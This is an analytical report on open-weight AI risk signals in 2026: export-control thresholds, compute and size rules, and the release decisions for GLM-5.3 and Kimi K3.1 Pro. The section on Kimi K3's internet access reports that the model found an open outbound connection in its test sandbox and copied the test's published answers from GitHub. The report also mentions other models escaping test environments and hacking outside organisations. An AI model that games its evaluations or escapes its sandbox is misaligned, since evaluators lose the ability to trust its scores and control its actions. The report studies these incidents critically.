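Running costs affect who can misuse a model and whether anyone will notice. The image models that offenders used in 2023 took up a couple of gigabytes and ran offline on personal computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, so most people would have to rent machines to run it. The rental company may keep payment records and can close an account, even if it cannot see the requests. A drop in the cost of running a dangerous model therefore increases the number of potential attackers and makes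 them harder to find. This drop is evidence that future incidents are more likely, but not that any have happened.

Discussion in criminal forums is better evidence of intent. IPPPRI, a policing research institute, searched dark-web forums about child abuse for mentions of AI made during 2023 and got 19,951 results, including 9,238 posts. A keyword search in English cannot distinguish people who had made images from those who were curious, and it misses anyone who used other words. The researchers collected the data on 25 January 2024, when most of the posts were already months old, so regular searches could have given a much earlier warning. The foundation found that a guide dating from early 2023 had circulated widely on such forums, at about the time its analysts saw their first AI-generated images.

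Forum talk was reliable in the abuse case because members were sharing methods they used themselves. Sellers of hacking tools have more reason to exaggerate. De Gregorio cites Xanthorox AI, which appeared on dark-web forums in early 2025 as a system built for cyberattacks that runs on private machines. The offer shows that the seller expects to find buyers, but investigators would have to obtain and test the product to learn whether it helps them.

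NTIA's *Policy Approaches* recognises that monitoring has to cover social and economic conditions as well as models, and warns that this would take significant investment across government. Much of the value of monitoring would come from repeating the same measurement, as Thorn did, because a single count of downloads or posts provides no basis for comparison.

### Kimi K3's internet access during a test

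In August 2026, the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had reached the internet from a test environment that should have kept it offline. The company was testing how well the model could defend computer systems. Business Standard reported that the environment blocked incoming connections but allowed outgoing ones. Kimi K3 found this gap while inspecting the environment, used ordinary command-line tools to reach the code-sharing site GitHub, and copied the test's published solutions.

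Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, called this "specification gaming", meeting the literal goal of a task in a way its designers did not intend. The model did not exploit an unknown software flaw or hack an outside system. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* says the test environment belonged to UK AISI, while Business Standard says it was built on the institute's benchmark software. If Business Standard is right, the incident is not evidence that the institute's own test systems are insecure.

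The episode is best seen as a near miss. There was no attacker or victim, but the model went outside the intended limits of its task, and the same behaviour could damage a company that gave it access to important systems. Singer went further and told Bloomberg that Kimi K3's lack of guardrails "makes this a very good hacking model". The incident is poor evidence for that claim, because looking up an answer through an open connection takes little hacking skill. Kimi K3's results on simulated attacks are a much better guide to its ability.

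The behaviour is also not specific to open-weight models. The Straits Times reports that models from American companies had escaped test environments in the preceding weeks and, unlike Kimi K3, had hacked outside organisations. The finding about Kimi K3 came too late to affect that model's release, since its weights had been public since July, but it could still inform decisions about Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. That left at least two months to close the gap in the test environment and run the same test on the new model.

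## Signals that rules and release decisions have relied on

If a government waits for misuse incidents before restricting an open-weight model, the weights will already be public. The main rules and release decisions of 2026 relied on earlier signals, including a model's size, its training compute, its rank on public leaderboards and its developer's own tests.

### China's draft export catalogue

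On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts 23 AI entries, of which 6 are bans and 17 require a licence. One licence entry covers the "core technologies" of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. A model can fall under it in three ways:

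- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters (weights).
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

Sources disagree about whether a model has to meet one of these conditions or several. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described the entry as applying to models that are trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy, and that also pass the size or ranking threshold. But the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, citing the ministries' annex, calls the three thresholds alternatives, and law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also joins them with "or". Both firms treat training on important data as a separate ground for restriction, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal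 adds that a model exempt on that ground can still be restricted under the others. The law firms' reading is more reliable because it follows the structure of the annex, so meeting one threshold is enough.

The controls treat published weights differently depending on when they came out. The commerce ministry told reporters that technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would stay outside the controls. New open-source releases would get an automatic licence, which essentially lets a company export as soon as it files. Kimi K3's weights have been public since July, so they would be exempt. The developer of a new model of the same size would only have to file before publishing.

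A private transfer could face closer checks than publication. A foreign customer can use a restricted model over the internet without an export licence, but running the model abroad counts as an export. The ministry offers automatic licences to companies that run the model on their own overseas cloud. A company would apparently need an ordinary licence to give the weights to one foreign hospital, even though it could publish the same weights with an automatic licence.

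Treating publication more leniently than supply to a known customer makes little sense as protection against misuse, because a known customer is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous downloader. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the large-model entry as mainly protecting Chinese companies' intellectual property. The ministry also says it wants to support open-source development, which would explain the leniency toward publication.

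Other entries in the draft are closer to a test of danger. The ministries would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if the technology meets specified thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws when it exceeds specified benchmarks. It is unclear how either entry would apply to a general-purpose model with these capabilities. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest the classification may depend partly on whether a system is designed mainly for sensitive uses, which could leave general-purpose models out of the ban.

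The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, defended the draft as a routine revision. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed, and China does not appear to have published a final catalogue.

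One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. Registration is not a licence, and exporters judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list.

IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reported on 23 October that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Its source, a social media account run by the state broadcaster, had posted the news the day before, so the process took the companies at most six days. By ChinaTalk's count, DeepSeek had no model above two trillion parameters at the time. It may have registered because of its ranking, because of a larger new model, or as a precaution.

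If filing leads to approval on the same day, the ministries will learn about a release but have no time to test the model. UK AISI and CAISI needed a week for even a partial assessment of Kimi K3. However, Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, cites the analyst Alex Colville, who finds it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice.

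### Compute and size

| Signal in the draft | When the developer knows it | Released Chinese models above the threshold, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 training operations | Before training, from the plan | None |
| Two trillion parameters | Before training | Four |
| World top ten | After public testing | Depends on the ranking |

Developers know compute and size earliest because they choose them. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations *C* needed to train a language model is:

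**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

*N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their weights at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, going by its name, has 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active for each token. By the rule of thumb, it would need to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. A model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would need only about 7 trillion.

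The compute and parameter thresholds cover different sets of models. ChinaTalk, using estimates from Epoch AI, reports that the Chinese models with the most training compute had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the compute threshold. Four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same compute figure, 10^26 operations, as did a January 2025 export rule that the US government rescinded that May. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also uses it. The commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice when drafting the catalogue. The figure is therefore familiar to companies, but its repeated use doesn't show that models become dangerous at that level of compute.

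A government that collected these figures before training started could have months of notice, far more than testing a finished model allows. But the figures are poor evidence of danger. NTIA cited Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the larger Llama 2 70B on several tests. Meta reports training the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion, so the two took similar amounts of compute despite a ninefold difference in size. Compute is a better measure than size here, but it still would not show that the smaller model performed better.

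In a more worrying example from 2026, the two-trillion-weight threshold covers Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, but misses GLM-5.3, which has about a quarter as many. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models at hacking and completed no attacks on Chrome's V8 engine in government tests, while GLM-5.3 completed some when Anthropic's researchers tested it.

Size also didn't indicate GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2, because both have the same base model. The extra training would have raised total compute somewhat, but that increase would not have shown that the gain was in hacking.

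Size affects who can use a model. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates their misuse among well-resourced attackers. If two models are equally good at hacking, more attackers can use the smaller one. A rule that covers only models above a minimum size exempts the ones that are easiest to run.

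ChinaTalk notes that developers could also avoid a two-trillion-parameter limit by building models just under it. A fixed threshold will probably cover more models over time as developers build larger ones, whether or not those models are dangerous. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

### World ranking as a threshold

A ranking is based on what models can do, so it could cover a small but capable model such as GLM-5.3, but the draft's version is very broad. ChinaTalk quotes a note that defines the top ten by public evaluations from mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, on measures including overall performance, specialised skills, global usage, safety and training efficiency. The note does not name a ranking body. Even with only one ranking for each of these five measures, up to 50 models could qualify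 at once, and a company might need a licence because its model ranked in the top ten for safety.

A rank also depends on other companies' releases. A model ranked ninth in October could be twelfth by December because three better models came out. If those three were open-weight, publishing the first model's weights would add less risk than before, and dropping the licence requirement would be reasonable. But if they were closed, attackers would gain almost as much from the first model's weights as in October.

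A model's rank is available later than its compute or size because testers cannot rank a model until they can use it. If a developer publishes the weights on launch day, the model may have no rank at the time of export. Offering a hosted version first gives testers time to rank it.

### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai relied on its own capability tests when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks in August and gave vetted partners access first. The American and Japanese government assessments came too late to affect the release.

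At the time, Z.ai offered as evidence its own test scores and a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities the model had found in 269 open-source projects. Outside tests later supported the company's concern, but the model sometimes reconstructed code from memory, which is a reason to discount part of its record at finding flaws.

Two weeks gave maintainers little time for fixes. The list averages nine vulnerabilities per project, and if none had been fixed before the announcement, maintainers would have had to fix about 174 a day in total to finish before the weights came out. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and users still have to install each fix. Z.ai could have tied publication to the share of serious vulnerabilities fixed, with a final date so that unresponsive projects couldn't delay the release indefinitely.

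Z.ai's two-week delay is consistent with the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, which sets lower thresholds for open weights. But Z.ai did not say what score would have made it wait longer or cancel the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose two weeks because it expected repairs to take that long or because that was as long as it was willing to let competitors get ahead.

### Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro

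When Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general programming skills. It had to make these choices before it could test the finished model, so it was acting on a forecast that the model would otherwise become too good at hacking.

Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar version that had not gone through the changes to curb its hacking ability. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The changes doubled the failure rate, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

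An attacker might recover this loss by trying again. If the score is the chance of success on each attempt, and attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts with the published model would succeed about 96% of the time, more often than a single attempt with the unfiltered version. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that fails at a task once is more likely to fail at it again. The comparison also leaves out that attackers could restore hacking material through further training.

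Nobody outside Moonshot had verified these results when the company announced them. Because the test is internal, outsiders also can't use its 81.0% score to compare the model with GLM-5.3 or with the closed models that UK AISI and CAISI have tested. To judge the release, they would need results from a shared test such as ExploitBench, run on the model both as published and after retraining on cyber data.

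Moonshot said it aims to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the standard is weak, because a model could be far better at hacking than any downloadable model and still pass as long as some closed model was better. DeepSeek's release policy is stricter because the company also compares a new model with the strongest open-weight ones.

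Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, as promised. It places the model in the three-trillion-parameter class, which would exceed the size threshold in the draft catalogue. But the weights were public 11 days before the consultation closed, so they would now fall under the exemption for technology already in the public domain. ChinaTalk had noted in October that this exemption gives developers a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final. There is no evidence that Moonshot hurried for that reason, and it also released its previous model's weights 11 days after launch.

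### Decisions in the United States

The clearest American decisions to restrict access in 2026 involved closed models. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations doing defensive security work because it was concerned about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. As with GLM-5.3, the signal was a capability the developer found before general release. Anthropic could keep access limited for as long as it chose because it never published the weights.

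The Commerce Department ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, according to Shivam, three days after Fable 5 became public. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* gives national security as the department's reason, but that reason does not identify the test result or other evidence behind the order.

The hosted model could still be cut off three days after launch. To have the same effect on an open-weight model, the Commerce Department would have needed authority over the developer and its evidence at least three days earlier, before the weights were released.

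The government has less control over Chinese open-weight models. In July, the White House hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using these models. Those proposals relied on a different signal, the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from an American model. Distillation can be a reason to protect a company's investment, but it does not show how much harm a model could do. The ban would also stop only law-abiding American companies, leaving the weights available to criminals and foreign spies.

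Supporters of open weights argue that such restrictions would hurt defenders. In July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose first partners included Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. According to Shivam, the alliance argues that security teams need AI systems they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines, without depending entirely on a provider's service. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its own systems that month is a good example.

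Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run these models, so it gains from wider use of open weights. Its argument is strongest against restrictions based on size or compute, which would take models away from defenders without evidence that attackers would gain much from them. It is weaker against a short delay for a model that has already written working attacks. During a delay, the developer can give vetted defenders access, as Z.ai did, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may not be selected and would then have to wait for the public weights.
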